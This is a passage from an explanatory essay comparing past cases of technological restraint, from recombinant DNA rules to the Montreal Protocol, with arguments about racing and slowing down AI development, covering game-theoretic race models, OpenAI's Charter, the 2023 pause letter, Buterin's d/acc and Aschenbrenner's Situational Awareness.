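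Scientists learned little during those seven months about how dangerous the experiments were. Berg and colleagues admitted that the hazards had proved extremely difficult to evaluate. The main advance at Asilomar was the idea of reducing the risk by using bacteria and viruses so weakened that they could barely multiply outside a laboratory. The participants thought this could make experiments safer by many orders of magnitude. Most of the evidence about the danger came from research after the pause.

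In June 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines for recombinant DNA research, most of which it funded. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* explains that the guidelines matched each kind of experiment with a type of bacterium and a level of physical containment, from ordinary laboratory hygiene up to airlocks and showers. Some experiments required strains in which only about one cell in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. NIH could withdraw funding from scientists who broke the rules. It had no such power over private companies, but Johnson's *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (1982) found that most chose to comply. According to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, members of Congress introduced at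 least twelve bills to regulate the research but passed none.

The strict rules lasted much longer than the pause. NIH first relaxed them substantially at the end of 1978, after more than 250 studies had produced no sign of harm. The new version included a procedure for further changes, which NIH used often. It lowered the requirements twice in 1980, and in July 1981 it exempted work with the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which about 80% of studies used. Some biologists objected that the tests of risk were incomplete. David Baltimore, a 1974 signatory, wanted to go further and make the rules voluntary, but in February 1982 NIH's advisers voted 17 to 3 to keep them compulsory for institutions it funded. By 1995 Berg and Singer could cite millions of experiments without a documented hazard to public health.

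Most of the scientists involved gave up little by pausing for seven months. The rules that followed were a harder test of restraint, because by then people expected to make a lot of money. Weeks before the call for a pause, the *New York Times* had described how bacteria might produce insulin, and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg thought cloning might completely change how drug companies made such products. Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in November 1974, during the pause. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in April 1976.

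Some of the scientists racing to clone the insulin gene broke NIH rules. In early 1977, a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, used a gene carrier that NIH had not yet certified. Yi reports that the laboratory kept working with the results after discovering the breach and destroyed them only later. An observer in Boyer's laboratory wrote that among its young scientists "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

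The guidelines were strict about genes from animals and viruses because these might carry something unknown into the bacteria. Genentech legally avoided the restrictions by having chemists build an insulin gene from scratch, and its bacteria were making human insulin by September 1978. Navies had done much the same after 1922, when they built the cruisers that the Washington treaty left unrestricted. The guidelines changed how companies competed and probably slowed some of them, but they did not stop the competition.

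### Cloned and edited children

In February 1997 scientists in Scotland announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from a cell of an adult ewe. President Clinton soon barred federal funding for cloning people and asked private researchers to hold off. The Council of Europe opened a binding ban for signature in January 1998, and dozens of countries passed their own laws. The United Nations' 2005 declaration against human cloning is not binding, and the United States still has no federal law against the practice, but nobody has produced good evidence of a cloned child.

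Not cloning people has required little sacrifice. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, and a doctor with a similar record in people would have caused many miscarriages and probably some sick babies. Few parents want a clone when they have other ways to have children. An army wouldn't gain much either, since a clone takes as long to grow up as anyone else.

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that later generations inherit the change. It became practical after 2012 with CRISPR, a technique for cutting DNA at a chosen place. *Trust in Science* compares scientists' response to that of the 1970s, because they again began with informal discussions, then published a call to hold off, and then held a large conference. The organisers of the conference, held in Washington in December 2015, declared that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with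 an edited embryo until researchers had dealt with the safety problems and society broadly agreed to it.

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists in China and abroad condemned him. A third such child was born before a court sentenced him to three years in prison in December 2019. In 2021 China made it a crime to implant an edited or cloned embryo. Several prominent scientists called for a global moratorium on heritable editing in 2019, but others preferred to set standards for eventual use, and governments did not negotiate a treaty.

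The 2018 births show that a norm among scientists cannot stop a determined person who works in secret, and that a rival state may punish such a person for its own reasons. China jailed the scientist responsible and tightened its law, although many people had expected it to be more permissive than the West. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) cites human genetic modification as a technology that countries barely pursue, without any explicit agreement, although it would make them more competitive.

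That competitive advantage is still mostly hypothetical. Traits such as intelligence depend on thousands of genes, each with a small effect, and nobody knows how to edit that many safely. Most couples who carry a serious genetic disease can already avoid passing it on by testing embryos and choosing a healthy one. But the reward may be growing. In 2025 an American start-up called Preventive announced it had raised about $30 million for research on embryo editing. It says it will not try to create a child until the method is safe, so the norm against editing may be harder to uphold if the method starts to work.

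### Mirror bacteria

Many of life's molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves. Known organisms build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium, which nobody can make yet, would use right-handed amino acids and left-handed sugars.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against building mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural life. Immune systems recognise microbes partly by the shape of their molecules, so people, animals and plants might have little defence against a mirror bacterium. The viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it either. If it found enough usable food, it might spread through much of the living world, and no one would know how to remove it. The scientists thought building one would take at least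 a decade. They asked researchers not to pursue it and funders not to pay for it unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe. Kate Adamala, a biologist who had been working towards a mirror cell, gave up that work and signed the warning.

Scientists and policy specialists continued the discussion at conferences in Paris and Manchester in 2025. They disagree mostly about where research should stop. Mirror versions of single molecules could make good drugs, because the body breaks them down slowly, and the 38 scientists did not want to prevent that work. A mirror ribosome, the machine that cells use to build proteins, would make such drugs easier to produce but would also be a large step towards a living mirror cell. No treaty yet deals specifically with mirror bacteria, so restraint depends mainly on researchers and their funders.

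Mirror bacteria fail AI Impacts' test for two reasons. The known benefits come from mirror-image molecules rather than living bacteria, so scientists gave up little by stopping. The bacteria would also harm whoever built them, including an army that wanted a weapon. The case is therefore weak evidence that people will resist a large reward. It is better evidence that researchers will stop because of a danger they know only from theory, since some of those best placed to build mirror bacteria did so years before they could have succeeded.

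### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were already in refrigerators, spray cans and foam when two chemists warned in 1974 that the chemicals could destroy the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. The United States banned CFCs in most sprays in 1978, but production for other uses continued. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Two years later, in the Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to halve production of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. They tightened the limits several times, and richer countries had ended nearly all production by 1996.

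Poorer countries received money and ten extra years to comply. Members also restricted trade in CFCs with non-members, so a government could not expect to win the market by refusing to join. Every country eventually joined.

Scientists can check compliance with the ban on ozone-depleting chemicals by measuring the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the Chinese authorities acted. The breach went unreported for several years, but the ozone layer could withstand the delay because the damage builds up slowly.

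Restricting CFCs was fairly cheap, although this was clearer afterwards. DuPont, the largest producer, resisted regulation for years and warned about the cost, but in 1986 it began to support international limits. It was well placed to sell the substitutes. In the late 1980s the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that complying with limits would cost the country about $21 billion over the long term, while the benefits, mainly fewer deaths from skin cancer, would be worth trillions. On those figures the United States would have gained by cutting CFCs even if no other country had, whereas states that fear losing a race do not expect to gain from holding back alone.

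### Nuclear power

Civilian nuclear power slowed without a treaty, in large part because of local opposition and stricter safety rules, both of which grew stronger after accidents. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* dates the start of American resistance to 1964, when a utility cancelled a plant at Bodega Bay in California. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, a year after the Chernobyl disaster, and Germany decided to close its reactors in 2011, after the Fukushima disaster. The same page estimates that the countries that held back lost between $1 billion and $10 billion a year, and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year to air pollution from the coal plants they used instead.

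AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* attributes a tenfold rise in the cost of building American nuclear plants to safety oversight. That probably blames regulation too much, because high interest rates and bad project management also raised costs. The page is more persuasive on how slower building held back the technology. Until about 1970, each doubling of total nuclear capacity had cut the cost of a new plant by a roughly constant fraction. If that fraction were 20%, five doublings would reduce the cost to about a third of its starting level. Utilities that built fewer plants had fewer chances to learn, so their plants stayed expensive, which gave them another reason not to build.

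AI developers would feel this effect less, because they can learn a great deal from models they have not released.

Many governments and companies gave up benefits when they turned away from nuclear power, but no single one could have captured them all. Much of the gain would have gone to people who breathed cleaner air, and a utility that built a coal plant instead still sold its electricity. The choice was also reversible. In 2025, when energy security had become a larger concern, Belgium repealed its plan to abandon nuclear power.

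### Were the rewards large enough?

The obvious objection to these precedents is that none of the technologies promised what people expect from AI. Investors hope that AI will do much of the paid work in the economy, and governments fear that a rival with better AI could defeat them in war. Italy had no reason to fear that France's power stations would help France defeat it in a war.

But people often judged the rewards to be large at the time. Berg and Singer recall that scientists in 1975 expected useful products from recombinant DNA soon, but that these took longer than predicted. The temptation was therefore greater than the early results would suggest. AI Impacts has also studied two cases with much larger estimated rewards than nuclear power. One is solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. AI Impacts estimates that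 it could bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year for about a thousandth of that amount. The other is testing COVID-19 vaccines through challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers. These trials might have brought the vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives, but nobody ran one until regulators had approved several vaccines on the basis of ordinary trials.

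For comparison, AI Impacts put annual funding for AI at around $100 billion in 2023. Funding has since grown several times over, but if the estimate is right, the benefits of geoengineering would still be larger than what the world now spends on AI each year.

Restraint held despite such large sums partly because the people who made the decisions would not have received the money. Regulators take the blame when they approve something that goes wrong, and get little credit when it goes well. A vaccine company could not have kept most of the value of ending a pandemic early. AI Impacts calls uncertainty about who stood to gain the biggest reason to question its own cases, since the real incentive might have been nearer $10 billion than $1 trillion. It expects AI developers to capture more of the value they create than the builders of nuclear plants could, so the comparison with AI spending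 is less reassuring than it looks.

The reply is weaker still on military power. No state in these cases gave up something it thought would let it dominate a rival. The arms agreements are better evidence on that question, and they include few examples of a state giving up a decisive weapon before it had one. The civilian cases do count against the broader claim that people always build whatever is profitable and possible. Genentech had investors, competitors and a product that diabetics needed, and it still changed its research plan to stay within the guidelines.

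Some of this restraint depended on a small number of people setting the norms. For decades, climate scientists largely avoided research on geoengineering. In 2006 the editor of a major climate journal broke this taboo, and within two years the number of papers on geoengineering had risen more than twentyfold. A similar taboo would be hard to establish in AI, where thousands of researchers have already built careers.

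Most of these technologies also carried risks that grew with the amount people built or used. By giving up nuclear power, Italy avoided the risk of an accident at a plant of its own, even while France built reactors. If a single powerful AI system could endanger everyone, a country that stopped alone would gain much less protection. The same is true of mirror bacteria, but nobody has yet been able to make them, so nobody could have ignored the warning against them.

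## 2014 to 2023: the race becomes the usual premise of AI strategy

In the 2010s, people who wrote about superintelligence mostly doubted that anyone could hold it back for long. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in *Superintelligence* (2014) that unless scientific and technological work effectively stops, people will eventually gain every important capability that technology can provide. He called this the technological completion conjecture. It has no timetable, so it allows for decades of delay, but Grace relates it to the common and much stronger belief that trying to slow any technology is futile.

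Bostrom also explained why competition to build superintelligence could be dangerous. According to *Superintelligence 28*, a reading guide to his chapter on collaboration, if several projects are close to building advanced AI and the first to succeed will benefit greatly, all of them may sacrifice safety for a better chance of winning. The winner might gain a **decisive strategic advantage**, which Bostrom defined as enough superiority for "complete world domination" (quoted in *Counter considerations on AI arms races*). Unlike a company that loses an ordinary technology race, a state that lost this one might never get another chance.

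Bostrom wanted AI projects to collaborate, partly to avoid such a race. But readers who accepted his account and doubted that rivals would collaborate had a reason to race too, so that someone careful would win.

### The model in *Racing to the Precipice*

A year before the book, Bostrom and two colleagues had modelled the race mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In their model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team is assigned a random capability *c* between 0 and some maximum *µ*, then chooses a level of safety *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

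A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Since dropping all precautions adds only 1 to a team's score, *µ* measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If *µ* is large, the most skilled team usually wins anyway, so it has little reason to take risks. If *µ* is close to 0, any team could win by taking more risk, so all of them drop their precautions.

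Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. It depends on what the teams know:

- If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, every team chooses *s* = *µ*/(*en*).
- If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses *s* = *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1).
- If everyone knows every capability, the leading team chooses *s* = *Δ*/*e*, where *Δ* is its lead over the second team.

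Whenever a formula gives more than 1, the team chooses total safety.

Suppose there are two teams, *µ* is 1.5 and enmity is 1. Team A has a capability of 1.2 and team B has 1.0. A wins whatever the teams know, but the danger varies greatly:

| What the teams know | Safety A chooses | Chance of disaster in this race | Average chance over all possible pairs of teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0.75 | 25% | 25% |
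| Only their own | 0.60 | 40% | 50% |
| Both capabilities | 0.20 | 80% | 52% |

When the teams know nothing, each has an even chance of winning. If A cut its safety from 0.75 to 0.74, its chance of winning would rise by about 0.67 percentage points. Since a win is worth 0.75, that would raise A's expected payoff by about 0.005. But in the half of cases that A would have won anyway, its AI would now be one percentage point more likely to cause a disaster, which would lower the expected payoff by the same amount. The gain and the loss cancel out, so both teams stay at 0.75.

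A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble. It will probably lose if it is careful, and its recklessness does harm only if it wins. Stronger teams then have to cut safety too, or weaker ones will overtake them. In this example, every team sets its safety at half its capability, so even the strongest possible team, with a capability of 1.5, is only as careful as every team would have been if none had known its own capability.

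When both capabilities are public, B knows it is 0.2 behind and can win by setting its safety slightly more than 0.2 below A's. At this level of enmity B gets nothing if A succeeds, so it will undercut A whenever it can do so and still keep some safety. A can prevent this only by cutting its own safety to 0.2. B would then have to drop all precautions to catch up, and would cause a disaster if it won.

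Most of the average increase in danger comes from teams learning their own capability. Learning the rival's capability adds only two percentage points, because it can also reassure a team. Teams that find they are close give up nearly all their safety, but a team that finds it is ahead by 1 or more gives up none. If enmity falls to 0.5, the average chance of disaster is zero when teams don't know any capabilities, including their own, 33% when they know only their own, and 30% when all capabilities are public. Five teams with an enmity of 1 face a risk of at least 70% in all three situations.

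Armstrong and colleagues conclude that rivals should build trust, share discoveries or merge their projects. They also suggest that teams keep their capabilities secret when hostility between them is high, though they note that secrecy can make agreements harder to reach. This advice is hard to reconcile with arms control, because inspections give rivals information about each other. But inspectors could, in principle, confirm that a company is keeping to a limit without revealing how good its models are.

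The result also depends on the assumption that the team with the highest score always wins. If luck can still decide a race between close rivals, a team gains less from a small cut in safety, and making capabilities public can be safer than keeping them private.

More importantly, every team in the model is already racing and cannot wait or make a deal with the others, so the model cannot show whether real developers would race. Armstrong and colleagues mention agreements as a way to escape the equilibrium but do not model them.

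### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI's founders started from something close to the race assumption. In May 2015 Sam Altman, later its chief executive, wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They and several others founded OpenAI that December. The email became public years later in a lawsuit between the two men.

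In January 2017, AI researchers met at Asilomar, where biologists had discussed recombinant DNA in 1975. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, arranged the meeting and published a list of principles from it. *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?* (Conn, 2017) discusses the principle on avoiding races, under which teams should cooperate so that none would cut corners on safety standards. Unlike the biologists, the AI researchers did not agree to put off any experiments.

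The following year OpenAI went further in its Charter. It was worried that late-stage development could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions", so it said it would "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements, but its example of a typical trigger was a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

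In the 2013 model's terms, OpenAI was promising no enmity towards a careful rival. A developer that truly didn't mind who won would have no reason to cut back on safety to get ahead.

The promise was weak in practice because OpenAI would judge for itself whether a rival shared its values and was careful enough. Companies that each believe they are the most responsible could all make this promise in good faith and never act on it. Anthropic's founders, for instance, left OpenAI partly because they disagreed with it about safety. The Charter also committed OpenAI to staying "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", on the grounds that advocacy alone would not be enough, so OpenAI planned to keep competing at the front until the promise took effect.

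In early 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* still listed the promise, along with a cap on shareholders' returns, among the ways the company had tried to align its incentives with a good outcome. A new statement of principles, which OpenAI published in April 2026, omits the promise. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, took this to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside. That may be right, but OpenAI had not formally withdrawn the promise, and the Charter was still on its website in June 2026. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and other AGI developers to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further", but does not say what would trigger such a period or who would decide when it was over.

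### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Whether rivals can trust a promise to hold back depends on what they would gain by breaking it. Grace compares several simple games to show this. In her version of an arms race, building weapons costs each side 1 unit, and a side that builds alone takes 10 units from the other. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's:

| | B holds back | B builds |
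|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −10, 9 |
| **A builds** | 9, −10 | −1, −1 |

This is a **prisoner's dilemma**. If B holds back, A gets 9 by building and 0 by holding back. If B builds, A loses 1 by building and 10 by holding back. Whatever B does, A does better by building. The same is true for B, so both build and end up worse off than if neither had. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) finds the same structure in the case for racing to AGI, but disputes that case.

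Grace then adds a 50% chance that building AI destroys everything, which costs each side 10 units however many of them build. If the world survives, a side that built alone still takes 10 from the other. The expected payoffs become:

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −10, −1 |
| **A builds** | −1, −10 | −6, −6 |

A now does best by doing whatever B does. Game theorists call this a **stag hunt**, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag if they all cooperate, but are each tempted to leave and catch a hare alone. Both sides will hold back if each expects the other to, and both will build if each expects the other to build. In either case, neither can do better by changing course alone.

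A treaty would have to do different things in the two games. In the prisoner's dilemma, a side that secretly breaks the deal gains 9 units, so the treaty needs a good chance of detection and a penalty that outweighs the gain. Rivals who meet repeatedly can punish each other later, which is how many real agreements survive. That threat is a weak deterrent if the cheater wins a decisive strategic advantage, because the loser may be unable to punish anyone afterwards.

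In the stag hunt, a side that breaks the deal loses 1 unit even if nobody finds out, so the treaty mainly has to reassure each side that the other will hold back. This still takes a lot of trust, because a side that holds back alone loses 10 units. With these payoffs, A should hold back only if it is more than 80% sure that B will. Inspections would help by raising A's confidence, even without a penalty for cheating.

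Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt depends only on how dangerous AI is. With Grace's figures, it is a prisoner's dilemma if the chance that AI destroys humanity is below 45%, and a stag hunt if the chance is between 45% and 90%. Above 90%, neither side gains by building AI, whatever the other does. The median machine-learning researcher in the survey she cites put the chance at only 5 to 10%, which would make the race a prisoner's dilemma.

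But Grace made up the payoffs to illustrate the point, and in them extinction is no worse than losing to a rival. If extinction were ten times as bad, the game would become a stag hunt at a risk of about 8%. Governments could therefore agree about the risk and still disagree about which game they are in.

But the 90% threshold does not depend on how bad extinction would be. In this game a second builder adds nothing to the danger, so if A is sure that B will build, A faces the same risk of catastrophe either way, and its choice depends only on what happens if the world survives. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model, in which fear of coming second can keep developers racing however large the shared catastrophe would be. Fear of catastrophe can therefore stop a race only if each side believes that the other might stop,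 or that joining in would make a disaster more likely.

### The race between states, and its first critics

By 2018 governments were talking about a race too. China had set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, and Vladimir Putin had said that whichever nation led in AI would "become the ruler of the world".

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that calling AI development a race was dangerous in itself, apart from the dangers of an actual race. Either could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and governance, or make conflict more likely. They asked what AI researchers could do about these dangers and looked for ways to describe AI development that would encourage collaboration. The paper shared the best paper award at a leading conference on AI and ethics. Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Armstrong and colleagues had thanked for his help with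 their model, returned to the subject in 2025.

*The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) describes another way that talk of a race could do harm. People who believe they are in a race start to see ethical objections as "impediments" and drop them from research altogether. *Killer Apps*, published the same year by the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that the idea of an AI arms race rests on a mistaken view of the risks and creates new risks.

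None of this work measured how much difference the rhetoric made, which would be hard to do. As Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh acknowledged, people were talking about a race partly because companies really were competing for a small number of researchers and states had announced ambitious goals.

The atomic bomb is one clear precedent for a race that turned out to have only one serious competitor. Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard urged the United States to work on a bomb because they feared that Germany would get one first. Germany had given up on a full-scale bomb programme by 1942, but the Allies did not know this until late 1944. The American project continued even then, and Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to leave it because Germany had given up. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) reports that Einstein and Szilard later called their involvement the greatest mistake of their lives,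 and warns that AI experts could make a similar one.

Einstein and Szilard could not have known in 1939 what Germany would decide, so their fear was reasonable when they acted on it. The stronger lesson is that almost nobody changed course in 1944, when better information became available.

The race premise gained influence in Washington after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how people with an interest in advanced AI took advisory jobs in the Biden administration. One of them, Jason Matheny, had worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford. Three ideas became popular among policymakers: AGI would arrive soon, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever built it first would dominate for good. Together they implied that the United States had to stop China from building AGI first. The prospect of a decisive strategic advantage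 now gave officials a reason to win the race, though Bostrom had described it to explain why a race would be dangerous.

### Grace's case for slowing down

Even people who expected AI to kill everyone often took the race as given. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first to warn about superintelligence, wrote in 2022 that if DeepMind and Anthropic both held back, Facebook's researchers would destroy the world perhaps a year later. Grace published *Let's think about slowing down AI* that December because, in her experience, people worried about AI had barely considered slowing it down. They had spent over a decade trying to design a safe superintelligence, an extremely ambitious goal, yet they dismissed persuading people not to build a dangerous one as unrealistic.

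The main objection to slowing down was that if "we" did, somebody worse would win. Grace asks who "we" are. If only fear of China keeps the United States from restraining AI, then China could propose a mutual slowdown and expect the Americans to agree. An argument that one country can do nothing alone may therefore show that another country has a good opportunity to act.

Grace also disputes that a careful developer should race against a reckless one. In one of her examples, AI built without any safety work has a 7% chance of causing doom, and your rival spends nothing on safety. If you also spend nothing, you have an even chance of winning, but the risk is 7% whoever wins. If you spend everything on safety, you will certainly lose, but half of your safety work carries over to the rival's AI, which on a simple reading halves the chance of doom. She finds that spending everything on safety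 is the better choice, even though the rival is slightly more likely than you to misuse a superintelligence that works.

The answer depends on how much of your safety work the rival uses. If it used none, giving up the race would leave the risk at 7%. Grace says her models probably aren't very good. She uses them to show that the case for racing is not obvious, and they support that.

Others objected that a delay would be too short to matter, or that coordinating the whole world was hopeless. Grace replies that one extra year gives eight billion people more time to improve the situation, and that international relations and public opinion can change quickly. She also thinks coordination often doesn't need a treaty. Countries may adopt similar rules because they have similar interests, and people avoid many activities because others disapprove. She guesses that convincing the ten most relevant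 leaders of AI companies would be enough for a decent slowdown.

By 2023 the heads of several leading companies had said publicly that AI might cause human extinction, and they kept building it. Grace may still be right that their agreement would be enough, but each would have to be convinced that the others would stop, as well as that the danger was real. In Time magazine in 2023, she gave another reason they might not stop, which is that whether Meta beats Microsoft matters a great deal to people who hope to get rich or famous from winning, even though it may hardly matter to the public. A race can therefore be a prisoner's dilemma for the people running it even when it is a stag hunt for society.

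Some critics feared that a campaign to slow AI would turn AI researchers against people worried about safety. Grace thinks most researchers do not want to destroy the world either, so asking them to be careful is hardly a betrayal. Other critics worried that ignorant regulators would write the wrong rules, and she replies that bad rules would still slow AI down. That is true if delay is the only goal, but a clumsy rule could also slow safety research or push the work to a country with no rules.

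Grace was least certain about the argument that faster progress now might be safer. Safety research may be more useful when researchers can study more advanced models. If a developer can delay for only a limited time, it might then do better to save the delay for later. She found no decisive analysis on either side. She tentatively thought people should try to slow AI down, but she argued mainly that they should stop dismissing the idea without thinking about it.

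### The pause letter of March 2023

On 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They described an "out-of-control race" to build AI systems that even their creators could not understand or reliably control. During the pause, developers and independent experts would agree on shared safety rules. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers, and they asked governments to impose one if the companies did not act quickly. They argued that society could pause a technology because it had already done so with human cloning and heritable genome editing.

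More than 30,000 people signed the letter, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and Elon Musk. Some early signatures were fake, including one in the name of Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who said he disagreed with the letter's premise. Yudkowsky, who now wanted an indefinite worldwide halt, refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little.

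No leading company announced a pause. In April Altman said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time, but he criticised the letter for lacking technical detail. OpenAI also kept improving GPT-4. In May Google announced it was training a new model, Gemini. When it released Gemini in December, it reported that the largest version beat GPT-4 on most standard tests. Musk had registered his AI company, xAI, two weeks before the letter came out, and he launched it publicly in July.

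The companies' refusal is weak evidence that they would reject any slowdown. None of them had any assurance from the letter that the others would stop, so a company that wanted a joint pause still had reason to keep going. Compliance would also have been hard to check. OpenAI had not disclosed how large GPT-4 was or how much compute it had used, so a rival could not easily tell whether its own next model would be over the limit. The US government could have set and enforced a limit, but it did not impose a pause.

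On 30 May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined hundreds of AI scientists in signing a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement was one sentence long and included no call to slow AI development.

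## 2023 to 2026: the optimistic scenarios, one by one

The company heads who signed the extinction warning in May 2023 did not say in it how they hoped to avoid the danger. Over the next three years, two of them described futures in which AI goes well, and so did researchers, forecasters and government planners. Few of these writers say outright whether they assume a race. The verdicts here rest on the four questions: whether one side has to be ahead, what sets the pace, whom the plan binds, and what happens if a rival breaks the deal.

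### Buterin and defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, published *My techno-optimism* in November 2023. At the time, some investors and programmers were calling for all technology to advance as fast as possible. Buterin sympathised, but he wanted people to choose which technologies to speed up. He called his alternative d/acc, where the "d" can stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy or differential.

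The idea is to change the order in which technologies arrive. Suppose engineered viruses will become easy to make in ten years, and the air filters and fast vaccines that could stop them will take twelve. Bringing the defences forward by three years would make them ready first, and nobody would have to restrain virus research or persuade a rival to do so. Buterin applied the same reasoning to secure software and to tools that help people spot false claims.

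Superintelligence fits this scheme badly, because Buterin doubted that people using ordinary tools could compete with it. He also didn't want one global body to build it. In nine small online polls, he had asked whether people would rather see advanced AI delayed by ten years or controlled by a single group with a ten-year head start. A majority chose the delay every time, whether the group was a company, a government or an international body. People who answer a cryptocurrency founder's polls probably distrust central power more than most, so the results are weak evidence of what the wider public thinks.

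Buterin was also sceptical of the opposite approach, in which many developers build many AIs and none becomes dominant. On Ethereum's network, the leading program's share fell from above 70% to under 45% only because people worked to stop any one program from running most of the network. An AI that could improve itself might pull ahead too quickly for anyone to restore the balance. He preferred to connect people ever more closely to their machines, eventually through brain implants, so that humans would be part of any superintelligence.

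Buterin's 2023 plan doesn't require any side to be ahead, and it places no binding limits on anyone, so competition would still determine how fast AI develops. He expected that somebody would eventually build a superintelligence unless a world government could stop every small group with a laptop. This is a weaker assumption than a race, because "eventually" allows for a long delay. He wondered whether a ban on the most advanced research might prove popular, but he did not propose one.

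Critics replied that good defences might take decades, while superintelligence might take six years. In *d/acc* (2025), Buterin called this the most compelling objection and conceded that he had offered only "vague appeals" not to build risky kinds of AI. He now wanted to start with legal liability for users whose AI caused harm, which would encourage companies to build tools that follow a person's intentions closely. He also suggested making people liable if an AI hijacked their badly secured equipment.

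If liability proved too weak, Buterin wanted governments to be able to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99% for one or two years. Industrial AI chips would contain a component that shut them down unless three international bodies all signed an approval every week. The same signatures would work for every chip, so nobody could keep one country's chips running without authorising every other country's. This would make it hard to exempt armed forces, which Buterin considered the most likely cause of an AI disaster.

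The weak point is hardware outside the scheme. If one country secretly had 5% of the world's compute on chips without the component, and the signatories cut the other 95% by 99%, that country would go from a nineteenth as much compute as everyone else combined to about five times as much. Buterin proposed random inspections, but the deeper the cut, the greater the advantage a hidden stock would give. He also called the measure a stopgap, since in five years a laptop might do what needs a supercomputer today.

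Buterin's 2025 proposal comes close to an agreement to slow down only in an emergency. Competition would set the pace of AI development until then, when a pause would bind everyone "on an equal footing". Buterin contrasted this with a 2024 plan in which the United States would first gain a decisive advantage and then make China accept limits.

### Aschenbrenner and the two-year lead

That plan came from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who published the essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, the essay on China, he openly assumes a race. He thinks an international safety treaty "seems fanciful", mainly because either side could gain too much by breaking out of it.

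Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to illustrate the value of a lead. The American-led coalition had weapons some 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000. He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive. The leader might even be able to destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could use them.

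A lead would also give developers time to work on safety. Aschenbrenner thinks they may need to pause for perhaps six months while AI is rapidly improving itself, or to move much of their compute from building stronger models to making them safe. A country two years ahead could pause for six months and still lead by 18 months, while one only two months ahead would fall four months behind.

The United States would offer China a deal only once it was clear that the Americans would "decisively win". They would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept safety rules and help stop the technology from spreading. Until then, the plan binds only the United States, whose companies would have to guard their secrets far better and build their largest data centres in democratic countries.

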